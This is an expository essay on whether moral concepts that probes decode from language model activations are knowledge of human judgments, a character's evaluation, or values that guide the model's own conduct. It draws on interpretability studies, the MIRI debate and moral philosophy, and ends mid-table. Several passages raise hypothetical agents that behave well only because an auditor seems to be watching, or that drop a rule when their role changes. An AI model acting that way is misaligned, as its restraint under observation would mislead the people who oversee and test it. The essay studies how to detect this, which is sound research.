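# Representing human moral judgments versus holding values in language models

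## The question and its three possible answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute long lists of numbers as they process text, and researchers can often recover moral concepts from those numbers. Suppose a researcher gives a model the sentence "While her colleague was at lunch, Dana took forty pounds from his coat." The researcher passes the numbers the model has computed by the final word to a small classifier already fitted on other sentences, and the classifier returns "wrong". If the colleague lends Dana the money instead, the classifier returns "not wrong". The model's numbers differ between the theft and the loan in a way that matches human moral judgment, even though nobody asked the model for an opinion and it produced no text.

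This result has at least three possible explanations. The model may carry information about what people condemn, much as it carries information about what they eat. It may be tracking the outlook of a character whose words it is producing. Or it may hold a value, meaning that the same internal state would count against stealing if the model had somebody's bank details and a use for the money. A bank deciding whether to let a model handle its accounts needs evidence that the model holds such a value, and a classifier that returns "wrong" for Dana does not provide it.

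### Text prediction and the tools for looking inside

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, they train it on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that this task is more demanding than it looks. A model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and something like psychology to continue a story. In their example, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post that he has secretly wanted for years, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can hardly predict the lukewarm reference without representing what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. Similarly, stories about theft tend to continue with anger, guilt and police officers,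 so a model that registers which acts people condemn will predict such stories better.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. A persona is any character whose words a model produces, and the Assistant is the default persona after post-training. Users can often replace it by telling the model to answer as another character, such as a pirate or a dishonest accountant.

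A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for every word or fragment of a word, a vector x of several thousand numbers, and these vectors are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to predict some label from the activations. It is usually linear, which means that it computes a score

s = w·x + b

and, in a case like Dana's, returns "wrong" when s is above zero. To get w and b, the researcher collects sentences that people have labelled as describing wrong or acceptable acts, and finds the values that best separate the two groups. The vector w is then a direction in activation space along which, on this evidence, the concept varies. Information that a probe can recover is decodable. The word leaves open whether the model uses the information: one can read the time from the shadow on a sundial, but the shadow does not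 move the sun.

To learn how a model uses a representation, researchers intervene on its activations and observe how the output changes. Steering replaces x with x + c·w, where c sets the strength and sign of the push. Ablation removes the part of x that lies along w by replacing x with x − (u·x)u, where u is w scaled to length one. Researchers can also ablate a whole component of the network. Two kinds of output matter for moral concepts. A verdict is the model's answer when somebody asks whether Dana did wrong. Conduct is what the model does when it has a task, such as settling an invoice, including when nobody has raised a moral question. An intervention might well change the model's verdicts without changing its conduct.

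*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these methods to the related question of which tasks a model prefers. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with downloadable parameters, two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. They used its choices over a pool of 6,000 tasks to compute a utility for each task, a number fitted so that the model chooses tasks with higher utilities more often. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe could decode preferences for tasks left out of its fitting, with a correlation of about 0.87 between predicted and measured utilities, and about 0.83 when the researchers left out a whole topic.

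They then tested whether the direction influenced the model's choices by adding it to the activations on one task's words and subtracting it from those on the other's. Across the range they report, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task went from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32. So even within one model, the layer where a concept is easiest to read can differ from the layer where intervening on it has the most effect.

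### Three readings of the theft case

On the knowledge reading, the decoded concept is information about what people would judge. The activations on Dana's sentence carry something like "people would call this wrong", alongside "this happened at work" and "the currency is British". This information does not itself favour or disfavour stealing, and the model can use it for any purpose. It is equally useful for writing a prosecutor's speech and a con man's lies, since a con man needs to know what his victims would object to.

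On the character reading, the decoded concept is the evaluation of whichever character the model is writing, so it changes with the character. If Dana's sentence appeared in the memoirs of a proud pickpocket, the state should move towards "fine", and if a magistrate took over the narration, it should move back. A chatbot in its default setting writes the words of the Assistant, whom developers have shaped to disapprove of theft, so a probe applied there would return "wrong" on this reading too. But people at large condemn picking pockets whoever tells the story, so if the state is information about their judgment, it should not change when the pickpocket speaks.

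On the value reading, the decoded concept is an evaluation that guides the system's own conduct across the roles and situations in which it acts. Suppose the model runs as an agent that handles a firm's payments, it could cover a shortfall by drawing on a client's deposit, and no one has mentioned ethics. If this reading is right, the state that appeared on Dana's sentence should appear again when the agent considers the deposit, and should make it less likely to take the money, whether its instructions cast it as a ruthless trader or a courteous bookkeeper. If researchers ablate the state, the agent should become more likely to take the money.

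The probe should succeed on Dana's sentence under all three readings, so its success doesn't show which one is right. People supplied the labels, and the probe only needs the model's activations to vary with those labels, for whatever reason. Each reading applies to a single decoded concept, not to the whole model. The same model could have one direction for what people condemn and another for what the current character dislikes. The two mostly agree in ordinary sentences, so a probe fitted on such sentences may pick up a blend of both.

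### Whose evaluation it is, and what it does

There are two questions. The first is whether the internal state represents the evaluation of people in general, of the current character, or of the system itself in some sense that persists across its characters. The second is whether the state only helps to predict words, determines the model's verdicts, or affects what the system does with a client's deposit. The knowledge reading is mainly an answer to the first question and the value reading depends heavily on the second, so the readings can overlap.

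The overlap is clearest for characters. If the Assistant is the character the model is playing when the agent handles payments, the Assistant's disapproval of theft may be what stops the agent from stealing the client's money. On the character reading, though, that disapproval might not persist if the model switched to a different character.

Gilg and colleagues found a direction that both follows the model's persona and influences its choices. They took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a benign task on the same topic, added the beginning of a compliant response, and applied their probe. Under the Assistant persona, the harmful versions scored lower than the benign ones by 4.52 on the probe's scale. Under a prompt that set up an evil persona, they scored higher by 1.15. A comparison probe, fitted to a separate model that encodes the content of a text, did not flip, so the wording of the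 conversation alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Across six other personas, steering with the direction raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average. The researchers point out that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its prompt, which suggests that the direction does not merely track obedience to the persona prompt. These results show that a representation can belong to a character and also guide behaviour. They do not tell us what Dana's probe has found, because the steering results come from Gemma and concern preferences among tasks rather than judgments of right and wrong.

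Gilg and colleagues describe what they found as an evaluative representation, meaning an internal state that encodes how favourable an option is to the system in its present context, rather than a descriptive property of the option. A model may represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. The word "wrong" sounds evaluative even when it means only "people would call this wrong", which describes the act just as "this is against the law" does. Because the definition refers to the present context, even an evaluative state may change when the context does, so finding one is not enough to establish the value reading.

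A model's knowledge of human moral judgments can also guide its behaviour. A system might regularly avoid whatever it predicts people would object to. Something similar may happen in humans. One participant in the 2023 debate on this topic argued that children acquire moral values partly by predicting how others will react to them. Philosophers of desire and moral motivation disagree about whether a person who refrains from theft only because others would object holds a value against theft. A claim based on probing that a model "represents theft as wrong" is incomplete unless it says whose judgment is represented and which behaviour, if any, depends on that representation.

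### Understanding human values and being moved by them

This worry is older than language models. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an early essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user wants his mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be further from its centre. The device can comply by throwing her out. Adding a regret button and having the device avoid any future in which the user presses it does not help, because a falling beam can kill him before he reaches the button.

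In a 2013 post called "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered the obvious objection that a machine able to do such things would understand what its user meant. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps in more detail than they could express them. But it would act on the goals its programmers wrote into it at the start, before they or the machine had that understanding. Instructing the early system to become friendly once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because programmers must turn that instruction into code too. If the code is slightly wrong, the machine's later understanding gives it no motive to correct the error.

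The post has since become a slogan for the gap between knowing and caring, but the slogan is less precise than the argument. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that Bensinger's genie does care about the exact objective its makers gave it, but not about what they intended. The genie has a hand-written goal, whereas a language model's behaviour is shaped by training, and what inner states result is a matter for investigation. The gap between knowing and caring can still arise without a hand-written goal. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of human beings, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not find contraceptives abhorrent as a result.

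Barnett's argument concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate: whether an AI internally understands human values, whether it gives users a working function that tells good outcomes from bad, and whether it cares about bringing about the good ones. An AI that understands human values may still not give users such a function, because it may lie or stay silent. Barnett says that MIRI's writers had treated providing this function as a hard problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving it at about the level of an ordinary person, since users can simply ask it. He explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares. He concludes that one of two hard problems has turned out easier than expected, and that MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more hopeful.

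Yudkowsky replied beneath Barnett's post that he had never expected prediction to be the obstacle, since a superintelligence would be able to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because someone must get it into a machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared the progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the mechanism if anyone could build one but are no reason to expect one soon. Barnett objected that this answered a claim he had taken care not to make, and he seems to be right. The two hardly differ on the facts, since neither denies that GPT-4's answers are sensible or takes them as proof that it cares. They disagree about how much of the remaining work those answers save.

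A system's grasp of human concepts surely makes some things easier, and others in the same discussion gave examples. Developers can have the system reason in written language, which people can read and check. They can also try to direct its behaviour towards the concept it already has of what people value, instead of defining that concept from scratch. The commenter who made this case conceded that current tools for inspecting and steering models are poor. A defender of MIRI's position countered that one could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That procedure is short and gives fairly human answers, but it does nothing to make a powerful machine act on them. The reply was that a stranger lacks the context and speed to advise on every decision, whereas a language model's moral knowledge is inside the system that is deciding. The knowledge is indeed more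 available in a language model, but this does not show that the model's decisions draw on it.

A commenter in the thread made a more technical argument that having the right concept may help less than it appears to. The argument assumes that training tends to produce the simplest goal that yields good performance, where "simplest" means needing the least extra specification once the system has its model of the world. As that model improves, "do what people value" becomes easier to specify, but so does nearly every other goal, including "do what earns approval during training". A better model therefore helps only if it makes the wanted goal simpler relative to its rivals, and the commenter did not claim to know whether it would.

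Barnett's second piece of evidence bears more closely on values than his first. He observed that GPT-4 can say what people intend by an instruction and also generally carries it out as they intend. The knowledge reading cannot explain this behaviour by itself, because something must connect the information to the action. One commenter accepted this and said that current models do care about people's preferences, but that it is still an open question whether they do so robustly, meaning without also caring about other things, with the right generalisation to new cases, and under much stronger optimisation than they face today. He would take it as a good sign if developers could make models that resist manipulation by their users without extra filters on input and output.

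Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, returned to the question in 2025 in a book on the dangers of superintelligence. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, allows that training on human text makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but adds that "this doesn't help much". It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, though both are very unlikely. A companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, makes a similar point about good behaviour: an AI could act nicely 95 per cent of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome later. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and two co-authors objected that the book offers almost no empirical research to support its claim that present training methods give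 AIs alien motives. They ask that a theory of how training produces motives make testable predictions about existing systems, not that it offer proof from a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

That seems a reasonable thing to ask, and not only of the pessimists. In the 2023 thread, someone asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. They also asked what it would mean for that claim to be true or false, and what he knew about the model's inner motivational structure that would make him more likely to say it if it were true. One reply beneath the post said that "predictor" only describes the model's format, since all it can output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. But the format does not settle how the model arrives at its outputs, as the person who replied agreed. Anyone who holds that GPT-4 cares about human preferences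 needs the same sort of evidence, and so does a researcher who reads "wrong" off Dana's sentence and reports that the model holds a value.

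## What it would take to hold a value

Whether a model holds a value depends partly on what holding a value involves, a question philosophers have long debated with humans in mind. People who say that theft is wrong are usually at least a little reluctant to steal. According to moral judgment internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation not to do it, though greed or hunger may outweigh that motivation. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, which most people have, such as the desire to act rightly or to avoid feeling guilty. On their view, a person without any such desire could make the same judgment and be unmoved by it.

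The two sides often argue about an imagined person of this kind, the amoralist. Suppose Dana agrees that she should not have taken forty pounds from her colleague's coat. She can explain why it was wrong, she isn't lying, and she feels no reluctance to do it again tomorrow. Externalists say that such a person is clearly possible, so internalism is false. Some internalists respond with the weaker claim that moral judgments must motivate people who are rational, or who are not severely depressed. The philosopher R. M. Hare offered a different reply in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he observed that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas", to report what others approve or condemn without endorsing it. If Dana means only that people around her condemn stealing, she has described their standards without making a moral judgment of her own.

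Hare's distinction is close to the one between the knowledge reading and the value reading. Language models learn the word "wrong" largely from how people use it, so an inverted-commas use is a natural first guess about what a moral probe has found. Externalism adds another possibility. A model might itself judge that stealing is wrong, rather than just report that people think so, yet have nothing that holds it back from stealing. The bank in the earlier example does not need to decide between these possibilities, since neither would stop the agent from taking a client's deposit.

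### Offenders who give the usual answers

Psychopaths may be the nearest thing to real amoralists that researchers have studied. They often lie, cheat and hurt people, and they show little guilt. One explanation is that their flat emotions leave them without a proper grasp of morality. In some earlier studies that supported this, psychopathic adults typically judged that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant was as forbidden as hitting a waiter there for no reason. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested the alternative explanation given in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

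The researchers recruited 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a forensic psychiatric centre in the Netherlands, along with 35 healthy men from the south of the country. They used a clinical checklist to separate the two groups of offenders. A stress test gave some physiological support for this division, since the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic one. Each man then read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a benefit, and answered yes or no to whether he would do it. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, like flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

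All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harms than to personal ones. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall willingness to cause harm (p = 0.81) or in the gap between their answers on the two kinds of harm (p = 0.80). Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care about it.

The data support this less firmly than the title suggests. Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming one person for the sake of others. The psychopathic group was on average more willing to do so in eight of them, and in four the difference was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With only 14 men in the group, differences of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the failure to find an overall difference is only weak evidence that none exists.

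The wording of the question matters too. "Would you do it?" is about what a man would choose, whereas the conclusion is about his understanding of right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits in 102 students predicted their answers about what they would do, but not their answers about what was acceptable. This supports the idea that judgment and choice can differ, but it also suggests that Cima and colleagues asked the less suitable question for measuring judgment. They did add a questionnaire with direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal, in case the psychopaths were lying about the dilemmas, but anyone who knows the conventional answers can give them.

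This is an experimental version of Hare's inverted-commas problem. In another experiment, researchers asked offenders to sort acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, and told them that exactly half belonged in each category. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the instructions made the task easier and that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers. Intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use moral words, so they may sort the acts correctly without relying on any moral response of their own. Higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist predicted worse sorting, but higher total scores did not.

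Standard dilemmas may also miss the judgments that psychopaths find difficult. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles and reveal little about how people judge acts that distress a victim. When participants were asked about emotional distress and physical harm separately, psychopathic traits did affect their judgments. However, a meta-analysis discussed in *Rational, emotional, or both?* found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments overall. So psychopaths probably know most of what other people know about right and wrong, perhaps with gaps where that knowledge usually comes from feeling.

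The claim that psychopaths "don't care" needs a different kind of evidence. Cima and colleagues relied on criminal records and on a checklist that itself counts lack of remorse, and did not measure their subjects' conduct in the experiment. But the other offenders had also committed serious crimes (35 per cent had committed murder, against 29 per cent of the psychopathic group), and they gave much the same answers to the dilemmas. An offence alone does not show whether a man who acts against his own judgment has no motivation to follow it, has some motivation that a stronger one outweighs, or is bad at stopping himself.

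A better design separates personal standards from knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differ only in what they know about society's standards, their traits should predict both sets of answers equally well. The results suggested that personal standards and knowledge of society's standards both play a part. Researchers could ask a language model the same two questions, although its answers would still be verdicts.

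### Believing that something is good and wanting it

Philosophers who ask whether language models have minds have proposed more explicit criteria. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein gave four for belief, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Accuracy requires the representation to be true where one would expect the system to have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to fit with the system's other representations, so a model that represents Dana's act as wrong should not also represent "Dana did nothing wrong" as true. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from coats to tax returns. Use requires that the system typically use the representation to produce its output.

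These conditions rule out many candidate representations. For instance, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe for truth fitted on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. But the conditions don't distinguish knowing about a value from holding it. "People condemn theft" meets them all as a belief about people. It is true, it fits with the model's other information about people, it applies in every kind of case, and the model can use it to answer questions.

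Holding a value requires something closer to desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews the main theories, including Jerry Fodor's representational account, on which beliefs and desires are internal states that meet three conditions. They have content that one can assess, for example by asking whether a belief is true or a desire has been satisfied. They have causal powers. The generalisations of common-sense psychology are also largely true of them, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

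Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems already meet these conditions. Their main examples are the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town in which each character has a language model, a written backstory and a file of memories in English. One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked what they would like to do, and their suggestions shaped the party. The sentence stating this goal has a clear content and causes the behaviour one would expect from somebody who wanted to hold a party.

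That seems a fair case for desire on Fodor's account, but it does not show that the model holds a value. If the programmer deletes the sentence, the model presumably loses its wish for a party, and a new sentence can give the same model a wish to ruin the party, so the desire lasts only as long as the role. The desire is also written in a text file that anyone can read, whereas a researcher who probes activations has to establish both what a state represents and what it does.

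Other accounts require a wider pattern. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models have desires, use a list from Timothy Schroeder, which Friedman and Duede reproduce. The list treats the belief that something is good as one sign of desire among several. According to the list, a system that desires something is typically disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring it about, to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be, to believe that it is good, to attend to reasons for it, and to notice information about it. The other three features concern desires in general: systems tend to want what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure but not pain. A system counts as desiring if it has enough of these features, but it is hard to know what "enough" means for a system that does not reproduce and may feel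 nothing.

Interpretationists rely on behaviour and do not require any particular internal state. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition, but apples don't. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2026), subtitled "an interpretationist guide", belongs to this tradition, and others cite it as an example of philosophers taking seriously the idea that existing models have desires. For an interpretationist, an agent that never takes clients' money, even though this sets back its other goals, may well want not to steal, whether or not a probe can find a single direction that explains its behaviour.

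Believing that something is good is different from wanting it, though the difference is easy to miss because in most people the two go together. A system could believe that something is good without wanting it, and if it aimed to cause damage, it could even use that belief to choose what to attack. People can also want something without believing it is good, as when an addict wants a drug that he thinks is ruining him.

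Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, shows how many things an apparently evaluative state in a language model could be. He asks whether models have states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure, and examines three recent studies that seem to have found some, including one on directions for emotion concepts. In each study, an internal state varies sensibly with what happens in the text, but Williams argues that we would also expect this if the state were something else. It could be a desire or preference, or a judgment of value, such as the judgment that ten thousand deaths are worse than a thousand. It could be a belief about whether the system is getting what it wants, or about how someone feels, whether that is a friend, a character the system is playing, or the system itself, which might be wrong about having feelings. It could also be some other representation of value, like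 a calm chess player's running sense of who is ahead, or a state with no counterpart in human psychology.

Most of these have an equivalent for a probe that returns "wrong" on Dana's sentence. The state it detects could be a judgment that stealing is bad, a belief that the narrator disapproves, or a belief that the Assistant is supposed to disapprove. Each would vary with the act much as an aversion to stealing would.

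One of Williams's cases shows that the candidates can be hard to separate even with behavioural evidence. Richard Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ended the conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy, though the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. These exits look like attempts to get away from something unpleasant, but Williams points out that the models might instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this judgment could produce both the exits and the reports of unhappiness. The researchers did not steer the internal state while holding the conversation fixed, so they cannot tell whether that state makes a model leave.

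The possibility that a state is a judgment rather than a desire is fatal to a claim about pleasure but much less damaging to a claim about values. If a judgment that a topic is inappropriate makes a model end the conversation, that judgment is already guiding what the model does. An assessor can therefore ask what a state does without first deciding whether it is a desire or a judgment.

Williams also uses a distinction from Chandra Sripada that applies to any attempt to measure a model's preferences. If a system's choices are consistent enough, researchers can summarise them by giving each option a number, but this does not show that the system computes any such number when it decides. Showing that it does requires an intervention. Williams regards the steering experiments of Gilg and colleagues, who could make Gemma choose a task it would otherwise have passed over, as the strongest evidence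 so far of something close to a common scale that drives choice. But he notes that ablating the steering direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the researchers may have found only part of the mechanism. They also got a null result when they steered a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

### Whether to start inside or with behaviour

A familiar argument for looking for values inside a model is that quite different inner processes can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not reveal which one is at work. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, criticises a well-known Microsoft study of GPT's intelligence on what he calls familiar philosophical grounds. He argues that its "black-box" method was wrongheaded and that researchers should examine activations and weights instead. Goldstein and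 Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. In an earlier version of the paper, they remark that evidence about behaviour is much more limited for language models than for humans, while access to their insides is perfect. Researchers can read every activation and weight, but they still have to work out what these do.

Friedman and Duede think this approach has the wrong starting point. Researchers find a candidate representation, compare it with a list of the features of belief or desire, and conclude that the model has the attitude if the representation fits the list. Friedman and Duede object that the usual tools cannot exclude rival explanations. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two coincide on nearly every sentence in the data. Similarly, a probe that seems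 to detect what is wrong may instead detect what people would call wrong.

Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. One can find out which attitude a person has by changing the evidence and the stakes separately and observing the effect of each. Fitting a probe to labelled sentences changes neither, so the probe would give the same result for belief and acceptance.

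The example also applies well to morality. A model might accept "don't take clients' money" while working as a polite assistant for a bank, but drop it when its job is to win a trading game. Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers look for this by varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the conversation so far. They cite a study in which extended reading and debate changed both the beliefs models stated and the choices they made. They say scientists can learn all this without first deciding whether a model has beliefs or desires.

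Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to argue for studying behaviour first. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had studied this with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly communication and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. The example is a good one, but it supports both sides, because watching behaviour told the scientists which signal to try, and they then had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth doing, but they say it is neither all of the work nor the largest part of it.

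Their criticism is convincing against anyone who infers a value from a probe alone. It has less force against someone who steers or ablates a direction and then observes what the model does across many situations, since that researcher is already studying behaviour. Behaviour doesn't always rule out rival explanations either. Suppose the payments agent leaves the client's deposit alone in a hundred trials. It may have an aversion to stealing, or it may expect an auditor to read the logs. Researchers can remove the auditor, but this only helps distinguish the two explanations if the agent believes the auditor has gone. Friedman and Duede accept that a system might change its behaviour when it detects an observer, and they treat this as a problem for test design. An assessor who can also examine the model's activations has another way to find out what the model believes about its situation,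 if the probes for this are good.

One of their success stories shows the same limit. They describe research which found that made-up statements from language models read more like stories than accurate ones do, so users can treat a narrative style as a warning sign. Nobody needed to look inside a model to discover this, but the researchers could tell which statements were made up by checking them against the facts. There is no independent record to check for values, such as whether a well-behaved agent is averse to theft or worried about being caught.

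Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the system would almost certainly fail it were the hypothesis false. An assessor needs this kind of test, but when Friedman and Duede apply the idea to models, they describe the converse, a test on which failure almost certainly shows that the capability is absent. If the hypothesis is that an agent has an aversion to stealing, every agent with that aversion might pass a supervised trial, so failing it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But an agent that only fears the auditor would also pass, so passing shows little. A severe test would have to be one that this second agent fails.

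They also concede that good behaviour in one situation need not carry over to another, and they see the resulting slow, piecemeal progress as a virtue. That may be true for science, but a bank about to give an agent access to its accounts has to judge how the agent will behave in situations nobody has tested. If the same internal state explains the agent's restraint in many different tests and also appears in a new kind of case, that is some reason to expect restraint there too. It is far from proof, since the state could be present in the new case but have no effect.

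### Four working criteria

It seems sensible, then, to use behaviour to determine what needs explaining and interventions to find out what explains it. The four criteria that follow apply to a particular internal state, such as the one the probe decodes from Dana's sentence, because the value reading is a claim about that state.

The state must affect what the system does, not only its verdicts, so steering or ablating it should change how likely the payments agent is to take the deposit. If ablating it makes no difference, that counts against the claim that the agent's restraint depends on this state, but it is not decisive, because another part of the network may do the same job.

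The state should also have the same kind of effect across contexts, whether the agent is a ruthless trader or a courteous bookkeeper, and with different tools, wording and length of conversation. Some of these contexts should separate wrongdoing from its usual consequences, for instance by making clear that nobody will ever find out or object. Otherwise researchers cannot tell an aversion to stealing from a wish to avoid complaints.

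Values also have to carry some weight against competing aims. An agent with no use for the money gives up nothing by leaving the deposit alone. The assessor should therefore make honesty conflict with the agent's other aims, first slightly and then severely, and see when the agent gives in. An agent that eventually gives in may still hold the value, since most human values also give way under enough pressure. The test is whether the state changes the point at which the agent gives in. An amoralist who says "wrong" and feels no reluctance would fail, because her judgment would not affect when she gives in.

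Finally, the state should be active even when nobody asks a moral question. Williams notes that pleasure and pain arise without anyone asking about them. A value should do the same if it is to be useful to the bank, because most invoices come without a moral question. If the state appears only after someone writes "Is this right?", it may help the model answer without affecting its conduct the rest of the time.

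On several of the accounts above, these criteria are too weak. On the hedonic theory of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without conscious experience could meet every criterion and want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that one can imagine an agent who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. That seems enough to keep the criteria when the question is about conduct. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by their role in the best scientific theory of human thinking, may also refuse to count a system that works very differently from us internally. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue a thing from finding it attractive, and a compulsion might meet all four criteria without any attraction. But he is concerned with what makes a life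 go well, and a compulsion not to steal would be enough for the bank's purposes.

Others would say that the criteria are too strict. Fodor's account doesn't require stability, so on that account the Smallville character really did want its party, even if one edit to a file could end the wish. Interpretationists would accept the behavioural tests but see no reason why one internal state must be responsible. For them, a model could hold a value against theft even if Dana's probe had found a state that doesn't affect its behaviour. A negative result therefore needs careful reporting, because it is evidence against interpreting what this probe found as a value, but the model may still be averse to theft through some other mechanism.

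The requirement that a value be stable across roles is the most open to dispute. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, whom Williams cites, argue that any mental states in these systems belong to the personas and not to the underlying model. On their view, the courteous bookkeeper may fully hold a value against theft, and the ruthless trader's lack of it is no more relevant than another person's vices. The bank would then also have to ask how easily its bookkeeper can turn into the trader.

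## What a successful moral probe shows, and how it is overread

A probe by itself tests none of these criteria, because fitting one doesn't change the model or give it anything to decide. How much a good result shows depends on how the researcher obtained it.

### How researchers build and test a moral probe

The researcher first chooses scenarios, preferably in pairs like Dana's theft and the loan, that differ in little except what makes one wrong. If the wrongful scenarios were longer or more violent, the probe could succeed by detecting length or violence. People then label the scenarios, and the researcher records the model's activations at every layer. Each word has its own vector, so the researcher keeps either the final word's vector or the average of all the vectors.

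Most researchers then fit a linear probe. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a more flexible classifier may compute the answer itself, whereas a linear one works only if the information is already present in a simple form. But if each vector has 4,096 numbers, even a linear probe can reproduce almost any assignment of labels to as many as 4,097 scenarios, including labels chosen by coin toss. Its accuracy on the scenarios used to fit it therefore means very little.

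For this reason the researcher sets some scenarios aside and tests the probe on those. They must differ from the fitting scenarios in more than wording. If Dana's theft is in the fitting set and a reworded version is in the test set, the probe may succeed just by matching the story. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* avoids this by splitting its material by scenario, with 350 scenarios in one part and 75 in each of the other two.

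If a probe does well on such a test, the activations vary with human verdicts in a simple way, and the pattern extends to unfamiliar scenarios of the same kind. Luck or memorised examples are then unlikely to explain the result.

### Why the labels cannot tell the readings apart

Fitting a probe only brings its score into line with the label, which is a human verdict. No step measures what the character thinks or what the system would do. If the character agrees with the labellers about every scenario, a direction that represents the character's view gives the same accuracy as one that represents the human verdict, and so does a direction that guides the system's own choices in line with both. If the character disagrees about 3 scenarios in 100, a probe that recovered the character's view perfectly would still score 97 per cent, and few researchers would suspect from that score that they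 had found the wrong thing.

The table gives invented answers for an imagined model. "Avoids" means the model declines to do or help with such an act when the decision is its own.

| Scenario (and the character the model is writing) | Most people | The character | The system's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana takes forty pounds from a colleague's coat (the Assistant) | wrong | wrong | avoids |
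| The colleague lends Dana forty pounds (the Assistant) | not wrong | not wrong | accepts |
| A courier opens a customer's parcel and keeps the watch (the Assistant) | wrong | wrong | avoids |
| A courier leaves a parcel next door, as the customer asked (the Assistant) | not wrong | not wrong | accepts |
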